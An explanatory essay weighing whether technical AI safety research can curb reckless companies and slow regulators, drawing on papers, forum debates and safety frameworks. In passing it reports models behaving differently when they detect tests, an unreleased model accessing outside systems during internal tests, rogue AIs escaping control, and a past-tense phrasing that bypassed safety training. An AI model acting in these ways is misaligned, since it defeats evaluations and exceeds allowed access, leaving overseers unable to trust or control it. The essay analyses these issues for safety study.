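# Can technical AI safety research address corporate recklessness and slow institutional response?

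## What are the risks in dispute, and what counts as technical research?

Technical AI safety research aims to make AI systems less dangerous through work on the systems themselves (training, testing, interpreting and monitoring them). Much of the field grew out of a worry that a capable system might pursue goals its makers never intended. Other dangers come from people and organisations. Company leaders may take risks for profit or power, companies may ignore warnings from their own staff, and governments may act years after a danger becomes clear. Some people hold that technical work cannot address these dangers. Others reply that a technology people understand well is easier to agree about, regulate and use correctly.

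### Work on systems and work on people

Technical safety research covers several different activities. Developers can remove passages about dangerous biology from a model's training text. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, cites experiments in which such filtering kept models from acquiring knowledge of biological threats. Testers look for failures before the public finds them; some discovered that putting a harmful request into the past tense could bypass a model's safety training. Interpretability researchers study a model's inner workings, and might look for the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a false answer. Monitoring means watching a system while it runs, for example with anomaly detection software that flags unusual behaviour and can trigger a fail-safe.

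Alignment is the degree to which an AI system acts as its developer intends. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) recounts a case where alignment failed. While training the early language model GPT-2, researchers at OpenAI accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, and overnight the model learned to write fluent text that was as offensive as possible. It had learned what the training rewarded, which was the opposite of what the researchers wanted.

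This definition doesn't require the developer's intentions to be good. A perfectly aligned system controlled by a reckless company does what the company wants. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) emphasizes this point. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work, and a group that controlled an aligned one could still use it to seize power.

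Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, draw the field's borders more widely. They start from a rough equation borrowed from safety engineering:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs only mean that the factors interact. A chemical plant can use milder chemicals (less hazard), stand far from a town (less exposure) and give its workers protective clothing (less vulnerability). In AI, alignment research lowers the hazard, monitoring lowers exposure, and robustness research, which helps systems withstand attacks and unusual situations, lowers vulnerability. Hendrycks and Mazeika add "systemic safety", research on the surroundings of AI systems, including the quality of the decisions people make about them. They also distinguish between risks from an individual system, from the organisation that operates it, and from society's institutions.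 In their anomaly detection example, they list reductions in system and operational risks but not in institutional risks.

Governance work deals with the laws, institutions and incentives that constrain whoever builds or uses AI. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) separates technical problems, such as interpretability and robustness, from governance measures, such as whistleblower protection, incident reporting, licensing and legal liability. The two sometimes overlap, because the paper also lists technical research that governance depends on. For example, lawmakers may want strict duties to apply automatically once a model can break into a power company. Making a test for that skill compulsory is governance, but somebody has to do the technical work of building it.

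Verification and the work of third-party evaluators are on the border of what counts as technical research. Verification means that an outside party checks whether a company or state is keeping a rule or agreement. A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or inspects its practices.

### Accident, misuse, structure and organisation

Writers on AI risk long divided harms into accidents and misuse. An accident happens when a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Misuse happens when a person uses a working system to do harm, such as committing fraud with a faked voice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that this division considers only the last step in a causal chain. They added structural risk, which arises when a technology changes the incentives around it, or when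 existing incentives push competent and well-meaning people into dangerous choices. Their historical example is the European railway system before 1914, whose interlocking timetables meant that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Historians still disagree about how much this contributed to the First World War, but if it did, the railways were working as designed.

Their modern example is more relevant to technical research. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed a brittle vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected her early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting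 the unit.

Better vision would not have saved her. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that technical changes are "not sufficient by themselves", and the case supports that claim. It doesn't show that technical changes are useless, because a brake with fewer false alarms would have given the engineers less reason to turn it off.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides the risks differently, into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs (systems that escape human control and pursue their own goals). Organisational risk covers accidents caused by how a developer works. Its staff may leak a model, its managers may suppress concerns, or it may spend too little on safety research. Such accidents can happen without competition. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk that had no commercial rivals. The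 leak followed a procedural failure and poor maintenance, and killed at least 66 people.

Hendrycks and colleagues label the causes in this category "accidental". The word fits the anthrax leak better than it fits their invented story of how the same thing could happen in AI, in which nobody at the company wants the harm but the executives are warned of the risk. In the story, the chief risk officer warns that the company's safeguards against hackers will not hold for a stronger model, but the other executives win the officer over. The officer warns them again before the next model, and the chief executive answers that things turned out fine last time. The officer resigns but cannot speak out because of a non-disparagement agreement, and terrorists later use the new model to steal nuclear and biological secrets.

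Commenters on the forum essay *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* found the same gap, since harm that is negligent but unintended sits somewhere between accident and misuse. One of them, the researcher Rohin Shah, replied that "accident" already carries blame in ordinary speech, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. His point about English is fair, but it doesn't help much with the practical problem, because the remedy for a mistake depends on who knew what at the time.

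### Gambling, drifting and acting late

Corporate recklessness means that a company or its leaders knowingly accept a danger to others that a careful party would not accept. Here is an invented case:

> A chief executive reads her security team's estimate that a new model has a one-in-twenty chance of enabling an attack on hospital networks. A competitor plans to launch in nine days, so she approves the release.

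Grey and Segerie call this indifference. They cite tobacco companies, which learned from their own research that cigarettes cause cancer but kept selling them and paid for campaigns to deny the link.

An organisation can reach the same release without anyone making such a choice. It can gradually come to treat breaches of its safety norms as normal because nothing has gone wrong yet, a process sociologists call the normalisation of deviance.

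> A company requires its staff to test each model for two weeks, but after three uneventful launches they finish in four days. No manager proposed dropping the rule, and none could say when people stopped following it.

Slow institutional response is the delay between when people learn of a danger and when a company, regulator or legislature acts on it.

> A regulator receives convincing evidence that a certain kind of model helps amateurs break into water utilities. Its rule takes effect twenty-six months later, after developers have replaced those models several times.

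Institutions sometimes have a legitimate reason to delay. Grey and Segerie describe the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can steer a technology while it is young but cannot yet see its effects. By the time they can, society depends on the technology so heavily that controlling it is expensive and disruptive. Bengio and Clare's report describes a similar "evidence dilemma", in which officials risk entrenching a useless rule if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait.

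More knowledge would help the people in these invented cases to very different degrees. The executive already has her estimate and goes ahead anyway. The testers also have data, but they have drawn the wrong conclusion from clean results, and a test sensitive enough to catch near misses might correct it. The regulator acts on evidence, so earlier evidence would bring an earlier rule, but the procedure would still take twenty-six months.

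Real cases combine all of these problems, and competition makes them worse. Grey and Segerie explain that when one company cuts its testing to release sooner, its competitors feel pressure to do the same, and all of them end up with less safety than each would have preferred while their relative positions hardly change.

### How a company decides to release a model

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Before a release, its staff, sometimes with outside testers, measure what the new model can do. They use fixed sets of tasks and red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. They compare the results with the company's safety framework, a published policy that ties levels of model capability to required safeguards. Executives then decide whether to release the model.

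OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets out two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model reaches "Critical" if it could open new routes to severe harm, which means OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the leadership "can approve or reject these recommendations", and a board committee oversees the leadership's decisions. These rules may soon change. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal tests.

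Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework. Under version 3.0, in force since February 2026, the company writes risk reports explaining why it decided to go ahead with a model. Its reasoning may include marginal risk, the danger the model adds to that already posed by existing models. GovAI, an AI governance research institute, reports in its commentary *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that any report relying partly on marginal risk needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees with a role in Anthropic's governance. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let the Trust request an external review of a report.

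The law now applies to part of this process. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described how its practices correspond to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice. But the International AI Safety Report found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision to accept a risk. The tests are also less reliable than the thresholds suggest, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in each. Better technical work could make the measurements more trustworthy, but the same executives would still decide what to do about them.

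### What the market rewards

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who made the decision. Bengio and Clare's report gives the example of a system that lets users fabricate intimate images of someone without consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that doesn't appear in the developer's accounts. When harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, companies have less reason to pay to prevent them, which economists call a market failure.

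A company may accept a much higher risk of disaster than is good for society, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a release would earn a company $10 billion and bring everyone else another $10 billion in benefits. A disaster would destroy the company, which is worth $50 billion, and do $1,000 billion of damage to others. A purely self-interested company releases the model as long as the chance of disaster is below 20% (10 divided by 50). For society as a whole, the release is worth the risk only below about 2% (20 divided by 1,050). The range between those figures is the dangerous valley, where the system is safe enough for its developer to release but too dangerous for society.

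Legal liability would make a company pay for more of the damage it causes. Bengio and colleagues call it uncertain whether existing liability law suits AI, since victims can rarely trace a harm to one design choice, and developers, application builders and users share responsibility. They also warn that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious rivals, and that governments may face a similar trade-off when they see AI as a strategic asset. They explain why competition would reduce safety work, but don't measure how much it has reduced testing so far. They note that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though there is limited evidence on whether these work in the long run.

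The report sorts the obstacles to managing AI risk into gaps in scientific understanding, unequal access to information, market failures, and weak or uncoordinated institutions. Technical research addresses the scientific gaps most directly. Market failures and institutional weaknesses create difficulties that, in the report's words, "persist even when evidence is available".

### The question and its possible answers

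If technical safety research succeeds, how much will it reduce the harm caused by leaders who take reckless risks, organisations that drift into unsafe practices and institutions that act late?

One possible answer is that technical research does nothing to address these problems, because the people responsible already have the warnings and techniques they need and lack only a reason to use them. A more moderate answer is that technical research is necessary for a good outcome but not sufficient. Zwetsloot and Dafoe took this position on the Uber crash, and *Against racing to AGI* supports it by arguing that several catastrophic risks would remain even after researchers solved alignment.

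On the most hopeful view, technical research is indirectly powerful because it changes what other people can do. Hendrycks and Mazeika expect designers to include more safety features when those features cost less, and Bengio and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, count on better tests to make effective rules possible. Someone who holds this view can still think technical research is insufficient alone, but they must assume that researchers learn something, executives or officials hear of it, and those people then act differently than they otherwise would have. If any of these steps fails, the research has no effect on the gambler, the drifting company or the late regulator.

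## Why do some researchers say technical work cannot reach these risks?

People who doubt that technical research can restrain reckless companies or hurry slow governments mostly rely on one short argument, though few of them write it out in full. It has three premises:

1. Some disasters would come from the choices of the people who control AI, or from institutions that fail to act, while the AI system does what its makers built it to do.
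2. Technical research changes AI systems and what people know about them. It doesn't change what leaders want or how fast institutions move.
3. A safety method helps only if the people who create the risk use it.

If all of this is true, technical researchers could succeed at everything they attempt without eliminating the danger from reckless leaders and governments that respond late. Technical research might still reduce that danger or be needed for other reasons. Some writers go further and conclude that the field does too much technical research, or needs no more of it, but those conclusions require extra premises.

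Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that no technical advance in AI is safe in itself, because its effects depend on who receives it and what they do with it. An AI system that obeys its user will also obey a user who wants help building a dangerous system, and a truthful system will give that user true answers. Interpretability tools help developers understand their own models, which helps them build the next ones faster. Critch wants researchers to think through who will pick up their ideas and how those people will apply them, but he doesn't conclude that researchers should stop.

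Critch is right that people can misuse research on making AI systems obedient, but they can misuse almost any useful technique, including ones that do far more good than harm. A researcher could accept everything Critch says and still spend a career making AI systems obedient, because they think these systems are much more likely to escape human control than to faithfully serve someone malicious. Judging the research also requires estimating how likely each kind of disaster is.

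### Disasters with a working system

Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who works on AI safeguards, argued in a March 2025 forum essay that alignment is enough for safety only if two conditions hold. No catastrophe may come from systemic effects, meaning harm that builds up as many people and systems interact, and the people who control AI must be reliably benevolent and responsible. He considers both conditions highly uncertain. He also expects powerful AI to spread to many developers, as earlier transformative technologies did. Even nuclear weapons, which might have let one country dominate the world in the 1940s, did not have that result. He thinks some of these many developers will almost inevitably be malicious or reckless.

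Nuclear technology is also Casper's main example of a danger that good engineering does not remove. Engineers have practically solved what he calls the "nuclear alignment" problem, since reactors reliably make energy and bombs reliably destroy cities when their owners want them to. He is glad that catastrophic reactor failures are rare, but people still live under the threat of nuclear war, and he blames institutions for that.

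The example shows that a technology can work as intended and still threaten everyone. It is weaker evidence of how much technical work AI needs, because a warhead has no goals and doesn't act on its own. A commenter on the essay made a similar objection, writing that the field began with the worry that an AI might have a mind and goals of its own and be indifferent to whether humans survive, and that Casper had left this out. The commenter accepted most of what Casper said as it applied to ordinary dangerous technologies, and even wished that the people who ran the American navy's nuclear propulsion programme set the culture of AI development. The objection narrows the premise but doesn't refute it, because the premise is only that *some* disasters would happen with a working system.

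In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk to other safety researchers, Krueger (2023) used two thought experiments to describe how AI that does what someone wants could still lead to disaster. In the first, everybody wakes up a thousand times smarter tomorrow, and many people start exploiting flaws in laws and norms that nobody today is clever enough to exploit. This case stands for AI that does what each user wants. It could end in something like anarchy, though Krueger allows that society might adapt its norms if the change came smoothly enough. In the second, only Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wakes up a million times smarter. This case stands for AI that does what its developer wants, and it could end in an extreme concentration of power.

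As an extreme example of an externality, Krueger also imagined a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars but had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With about eight billion people alive, the expected death toll is 8,000, while the owner's life is only one of the eight billion at stake. Krueger said he would like to think he would refuse, but he thought that if such systems existed, "we're probably all going to die very quickly". That doesn't quite follow from his example, because at those odds it would take about 690,000 independent gambles for the chance of disaster to reach one half. He must be assuming either a great many gambles or much worse odds. The owner's incentive to gamble doesn't depend on the exact figure, though.

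### What research leaves unchanged

Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, published *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* on his website in August 2026. His central example is an AI assistant for a doctor. The assistant could free the doctor to spend longer with each patient and explain things more fully. Or the practice's managers could give that doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors. The software is the same in both cases, and Schneier says market incentives decide which outcome happens.

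Schneier sorts the faults of AI into problems of technology and problems of incentives. Mixing up facts and falling for simple tricks are problems of technology, and he says the large developers have made progress on several such problems because they made them a priority. Who pays for the energy and whether publishers receive anything for their content are problems of incentives. He counts flattery as a technological problem too, but says developers choose to train models that please users with praise and an air of competence. This fault persists because the people who could work on it have other priorities. A new training method wouldn't change those priorities, which is what the sceptics mean when they say that research doesn't alter what leaders want.

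Schneier says society can make its technological and political choices independently, although he also says that markets and technology steer each other. He argues that different incentives produce different systems, and cites as evidence Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions built with licensed data, existing public computers and hydropower. His remedies are for the economy as a whole. He wants AI companies to pay their energy and environmental costs. He also wants higher and better-distributed taxes on profits, stricter antitrust enforcement, and a legal duty for corporations to serve more than their majority shareholders.

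This version of the argument counts against some governance proposals as well as technical research. Schneier thinks a pause on AI research, a moratorium on data centres and federal screening of frontier models all treat a social problem as a technological one. The objection seems weakest for screening, because an official who can stop a release is a check on the executive who wants it, whatever that executive's incentives. Someone worried about reckless leaders should want such checks.

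In a 2023 *Science* article, *AI safety on whose terms?*, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson reached a similar conclusion by looking at how companies and governments were setting their research priorities. They called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and argued that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies AI together with the people and institutions around it, can limit the dangers. They observed that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products. If those reports are accurate, a company's spending on safety research is a poor measure of how careful it is with the public.

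Caution also causes delays that researchers cannot easily engineer away. Krueger pointed out that an organisation takes weeks to discuss its results and reach a decision, while an AI system left to itself might take milliseconds. A company that stops to think therefore falls further behind a careless competitor as the systems get faster. Better tools might shorten the discussion, but the delay comes from people deliberating, so the company could eliminate it only by giving up that deliberation. For this reason Krueger dislikes the phrase "alignment tax", the usual name for the extra burden of making a system aligned, which suggests to him that a company bears the burden only once.

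### Could more capable AI fix the institutions?

Another commenter under Casper's essay rejected the assumption that institutions will stay as they are. The commenter argued that if people build powerful AI and manage to control or align it, the whole problem of coordination changes, because "you can solve by being smarter" most coordination problems. The internet and mass democracy have already forced governments to change how they operate. On this view, institutional difficulties that look permanent today would mostly become obsolete, and humanity faces a critical period of at most a few decades in which much of the work is technical.

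This argument directly disputes the premise that technical research doesn't affect how fast institutions move. Casper answered that it seemed to depend on normal institutions losing control, perhaps to a small regime, which he thinks is unlikely and dangerous to plan around. The commenter replied that the argument doesn't depend on that, and that smarter people could solve coordination problems with more integrity than people have in the past.

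Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, expects some of these benefits well before superintelligence. It thinks near-term AI could make it much easier for groups to find deals that benefit everyone, work through disagreements and hold one another to account. Suppose two companies would each test their models for an extra month if they knew the other was doing the same, but neither will show its records to a competitor. If both trusted the same AI system, it could read both sets of records and report only whether the tests had taken place. The companies could then make an agreement that they cannot make today.

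The same tools would help people who coordinate against the public. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* warns that confidential coordination tools could help people fix prices, run crime rings or even organise coups. Two companies could also use the tools that let them secretly agree on longer testing to agree to withhold the results.

How far this reply succeeds depends on why coordination fails. The two companies both want more testing and lack only a way to trust each other, so a better negotiator or inspector would help. The managers in Schneier's medical practice already know they would earn more by firing four doctors, and greater intelligence would only help them do it efficiently. The same goes for an executive who knows the odds of disaster and accepts them. Smarter outsiders might catch her sooner or bargain with her more effectively, but they would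 still need some power over her.

Timing is also a problem, because leaders will make many of their most reckless decisions while competing to build highly capable AI, before it can advise them. Once the new systems exist, their developers will probably have them before regulators or the public do. The commenter may be right about institutions twenty years from now, but that would do little to protect against a release next spring.

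Technical research could also influence leaders and officials by giving them better evidence or cheaper safeguards. The premise assumes that research changes what people know, while their motives and how quickly they act stay fixed. How much knowledge changes what people do is an empirical question that later sections address.

### Laboratories that ignore the safest equipment

Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, accepts that people may not follow good safety practices, but denies that this is a reason to stop inventing them. In the exchange under Casper's essay, he draws a comparison with biological laboratories. He says that the Wuhan Institute of Virology studies viruses with pandemic potential under biosafety level 2 (BSL-2) precautions, which he considers inadequate. He asks whether that means it was a waste of time to invent the technology for BSL-4, the strictest containment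 standard for dangerous microbes.

His answer is no. He wants one group of people to develop the technology and make it as cheap and easy to use as possible. Others should press laboratories to adopt it, argue against doing the most dangerous experiments at all, and work to stop bioterrorists. Each of these efforts is needed, because a campaign for better containment achieves little if nobody has designed a containment suit, and the suit protects nobody unless people use it.

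Byrnes applies the same reasoning to AI. He argues that to avoid extinction, humanity must either never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) or both develop adequate safety practices and make sure the relevant people follow them. He thinks each of these is very hard, and he doubts that humanity can hold back forever.

The laboratory example also shows that technical work can affect whether people use a method. Staff have a reason to leave equipment in the cupboard if it is awkward, slow and expensive, just as Uber's engineers had a reason to switch off an oversensitive brake. A method helps only if people use it, but technical researchers can partly address this limit by designing methods that busy people will tolerate.

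Developers may not use an alignment method even if it works. Company leaders would plausibly adopt one if they believed that an out-of-control superintelligence would kill them too. But executives can disbelieve a warning, or knowingly gamble with their own company, as in the example of the dangerous valley. They also have no selfish reason to adopt a safeguard against a system that serves them well and harms everyone else.

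Casper replied to Byrnes that he was also glad BSL-4 technology exists, and that he had never said alignment solutions shouldn't exist. He was addressing frontier companies and their allies, who he thinks focus on alignment more than its usefulness justifies. He added that progress on alignment can bring powerful AI sooner and make misuse worse. By then, the disagreement had shifted from whether technical research is enough to how much of it people should do.

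### Insufficient, overfunded or unnecessary

Hardly anyone in this debate disputes that technical research is not enough. Byrnes told Casper that practically every technical alignment researcher he could think of regularly discusses governance and competitive races, and asked whom the essay was arguing against. Casper answered that he was less interested in what people say than in how they act, and that he thought large parts of the safety community act as though technical success would be enough. He included most people who work on interpretability, deception by AI systems, and ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors.

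Claiming that technical research is overfunded requires comparing what an extra dollar or researcher would achieve in each kind of work. Casper wants the community to put its effort into building government capacity, increasing transparency and accountability, and preparing for disasters. Each of these might be valuable without being a better use of the next dollar than technical research. He and Byrnes disagree about the comparison, and neither gives figures.

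In the comments, Casper made the still stronger claim that more alignment research is unnecessary, saying that people are more likely than not already good enough at alignment. Byrnes called this a coherent position but strongly disagreed, since he expects future AI to be much harder to align than today's. He suggested that Casper write two posts, one with the good news that technical alignment is easy and one with the bad news that institutions are not on track. Byrnes would agree only with the bad news. His criticism is fair, because readers can find the case about institutions convincing without having seen much evidence that alignment is nearly solved.

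In support of his position, Casper argues that a future AI catastrophe is very unlikely to come from people following the best safety practices of their time, given the history of wars and engineering disasters. Byrnes agrees that the chance is low. But this doesn't show that the practices work. If 95 of every 100 risky projects ignored best practice, and best practice were completely useless, about 95% of disasters would still come from projects that ignored it. Finding out whether people already know enough would require comparing the rate of disasters among projects that follow best practice with the rate among those that don't.

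The unreleased OpenAI model that accessed outside systems during internal tests also makes it harder to believe that developers can already make their most capable systems act as intended. One incident can't show how hard alignment is in general, and a critic could blame careless testing. But the incident would be surprising if OpenAI already had this ability.

Casper has since gone further. In a 2026 interview with Shapira, who hosts a debate programme about the dangers of AI, he said he would like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. Shapira, who wants a pause in AI development and thinks companies' alignment teams do too little, was dismayed. Casper's proposal covers only alignment with creators' goals, so it leaves room for other technical work, such as safeguards against misuse. It makes most sense to people who fear the creators more than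 the machines, while those who fear the machines more will see it as removing a protection. Whether alignment research makes reckless deployment more likely is a separate question.

### The value of a little more of each

A small calculation shows what the claim about overfunding depends on. Suppose that a good outcome needs technical success, which has a probability of 0.5, and institutional success, which has a probability of 0.2. These are invented numbers. If the two are independent, so that success in one makes success in the other neither more nor less likely, the chance of a good outcome is

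0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10

Raising the chance of technical success from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the chance of a good outcome from 0.10 to 0.12 (0.6 × 0.2). Raising the chance of institutional success from 0.2 to 0.3 raises it from 0.10 to 0.15 (0.5 × 0.3). The gain equals the size of the improvement multiplied by the other factor, so the same improvement helps more when it goes to the weaker factor. Even if technical success were certain, the chance of a good outcome would rise only to 0.2.

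The calculation favours institutional work as long as the same effort improves either factor equally, but it may not, because laws and company cultures can be hard to change. If the money that raises technical success by 0.1 would raise institutional success by only 0.03, the overall gain is 0.02 from technical work and 0.015 from institutional work. The gains would be equal if the same money raised institutional success by 0.04. So someone who believes institutions are the weaker factor can still sensibly fund technical research.

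If the factors are not independent, the value of technical research depends on the chance that institutions succeed *given* that the research has succeeded. The table shows how the value changes with that chance.

| Chance of institutional success once technical research succeeds | Good outcome when technical success is 0.5 | Good outcome when technical success is 0.6 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
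| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.09 |

The top row fits the case where technical success makes leaders complacent. The row for 0.3 fits the case where good tests and cheap safeguards help officials do their jobs. The bottom row is close to the view of the commenter who expects aligned, highly capable AI to solve most coordination problems, which would make technical research clearly the best investment. In every row, raising the institutional chance by 0.1 still adds 0.05, because the chance of technical success stays at 0.5.

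Technical research could even do harm. Suppose it raises the chance of technical success from 0.5 to 0.6 but also speeds up deployment, leaving institutions less time to prepare. If their chance of success falls from 0.2 to 0.16, the chance of a good outcome falls from 0.10 to 0.096. In this example, the research does net harm whenever it lowers the institutions' chance of success below one in six.

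To justify using the table's more hopeful rows, those who say that research helps institutions have to show that it causes them to do better, not just that technical and institutional success are correlated. A careful government might fund safety research and also pass good rules, while a careless one does neither. The two kinds of success would then tend to occur together, but an extra research grant from a charity wouldn't make a careless government careful. Many of the additional technical successes would come where institutions are weak, so the real gain would be smaller than the table suggests.

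### Does the field choose problems because of who works in it?

Casper also suggests why the field would get the balance wrong. He writes that the safety community has always consisted overwhelmingly of "highly technical people trained to solve well-posed technical problems", who naturally look for technical problems to solve. He adds that the emphasis on alignment suits the companies because it directs fear at the AI instead of at them, and because the aligned systems they hope to build could bring them trillions of dollars and enormous power.

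The remedy depends on the explanation. If researchers choose technical problems because of their training, the field could recruit more lawyers, political scientists and former officials. If companies choose these problems because they are profitable, hiring different people would make little difference.

Byrnes disputed that the imbalance exists. He said that Open Philanthropy, a large funder, probably spends as much on AI governance and public outreach as on technical alignment, and guessed that 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, steers people towards the two about equally. He admitted that he didn't know either ratio. He also complained that if Casper defines the community as the people who work on interpretability, deception and similar topics, then the community works on technical problems by definition.

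Neither of them gave a count of technical and governance researchers, which is needed to settle the dispute. Groups such as METR would be hard to classify even in a careful count. METR, which grew out of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, measures what AI models can do. This is technical work, but companies and governments can use the results to make decisions.

Another commenter works on technical safety, broadly shares Casper's view of the problem, and gives almost all of their donations to AI governance. They chose technical work because it is their comparative advantage, and they tentatively think most technical researchers around Berkeley and San Francisco are in a similar position. If so, Casper is wrong about what these researchers believe, and a person's job is poor evidence of what they think the world needs. But the explanation partly supports his sociological account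 of the field, because a field that attracts mostly technical people will produce mostly technical work if each person does what they do best, whatever they believe.

There are better figures for the companies. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They put each paper into the category that fitted it best:

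| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Interpretability of a model's inner workings | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honesty of AI systems | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Removing dangerous abilities from models | 2 |
| Small models built to show misaligned behaviour | 1 |
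| Interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| Control of systems that may be misaligned | 0 |

The technical research in the mapping is heavily concentrated, with human feedback and interpretability accounting for 50 of the 80 papers. The mapping can't show how the companies divide their effort between technical and governance work, because Delaney and colleagues looked only for technical papers on safe development. They excluded technical research that supports governance and work on the settings in which people use AI.

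Commercial incentives explain part of this. Delaney and colleagues note that researchers first developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, as a safety technique. It also makes models more helpful to customers and less likely to embarrass companies by offending people. Interpretability research fits this explanation less well, but companies can publish it with little worry, whereas some robustness research would show attackers how to get past the companies' defences. The main gap in the figures is unpublished work, and the papers are now more than two years old.

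The absence of papers on interactions between AI systems matters most for the sceptics' argument. Casper's systemic effects would arise from such interactions, as would the future that Krueger calls a "primordial soup", in which people connect AI systems to one another and to everything else without understanding the parts. Companies neglect this technical research, and Delaney and colleagues didn't expect them to gain much more incentive to do it. Someone who shares the sceptics' worry about incentives could therefore want more technical work, funded from outside the companies. Krueger similarly told his audience that almost all the technical work people usually discuss aims to make systems safer, and that researchers should do far more to support governance.

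Byrnes's best counterexample to the claim about training is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field. MIRI did mathematical research on alignment for most of its history, then turned to policy and public communication in 2024. Evidently people with technical training can change course when they think a technical programme is failing.

But MIRI changed course because it had become pessimistic that technical work would succeed in time, not because it thought alignment was solved and only institutions were lacking. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* explains such pessimism by arguing that the fastest way to build more powerful AI reveals little about how it works, and that most research that would help people direct AI systems probably also helps them build more capable ones. The essay calls humanity's prospects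 of aligning AI smarter than people "quite dim" without a real science of artificial minds.

Casper therefore prefers institutional work because he thinks alignment is probably good enough already, while MIRI prefers it because it thinks alignment is probably out of reach. Byrnes's formula shows why pessimism about alignment favors institutional work. Suppose that technical success has a probability of only 0.02. A 0.1 increase in the chance that people follow good practices then adds just 0.002 to the chance of survival, because adequate practices will almost certainly not exist. A 0.1 increase in the chance that nobody builds superintelligence adds nearly the full 0.1. Someone who believes those numbers will campaign for a halt, even if every AI company has careful and public-spirited leaders.

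## How could understanding AI better make coordination, regulation and correct use easier?

People who defend technical research against sceptics argue that it changes the circumstances in which a greedy executive makes decisions, and rarely claim that it makes her less greedy. Her competitors may come to believe in the same danger, an inspector may get a test to run on her model, and a safeguard may become so cheap that she has little reason to skip it. If she skips it anyway, a court may be able to hold her company liable. Customers who want to use the product safely may also learn how.

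Rohin Shah made an early version of this case in a forum comment on a January 2020 talk by Buck Shlegeris, who then worked at MIRI. Shlegeris had justified his research mainly by its chance of helping to solve alignment. Shah replied that he also valued research because it trains people who can study more powerful systems later, and because it can show which systems are risky even if nobody has solved alignment. He also valued the credibility it gives the field, which leads the people who build AI to ask safety researchers for advice.

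Credibility is easy to lose, though. Shlegeris told his audience that some people thought MIRI had already hurt the field by "being crazy on the internet", leading respected machine-learning researchers to dismiss the subject after meeting one annoying enthusiast. Even engineers who respect a safety researcher's work may have no say over the release date.

### Agreeing that a danger is real

AI companies could coordinate more easily if researchers demonstrated a danger clearly enough for outsiders to repeat the demonstration. Each company would then come to believe in the danger and learn that its competitors believe in it too. If a disaster would hurt all of them, they would have a reason to hold back together.

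Shah expected people who understood AI better to be less likely to build risky systems, because nobody wants an unsafe one. Shlegeris gave the example of a car with a gun in the steering wheel that shoots the driver. It would be a disaster if everyone bought one, but nobody has to campaign against such cars because nobody would buy them. He thought anyone who worries about AI has to explain why it is different. One difference is that the car kills its buyer, whereas a dangerous AI system might make its owner rich and harm strangers.

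Better understanding of AI may also make requests for delay more reasonable. In a forum discussion about whether coordination over AI gets easier with time, one commenter suggested that "let's postpone running this AGI code until we first solve x" would become more compelling as x becomes clearer and easier to solve. A company asked to wait "until AI is safe" can't tell how long that would take or who would decide when to stop waiting. If researchers instead ask it to wait until it can show that a model behaves the same way when it thinks nobody is watching, the company can at least estimate the cost.

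But understanding a problem better doesn't necessarily make it easier to solve. If researchers discovered that a safety problem was nearly impossible to solve, asking companies to wait for a solution would amount to asking them to stop for good, and most would probably refuse.

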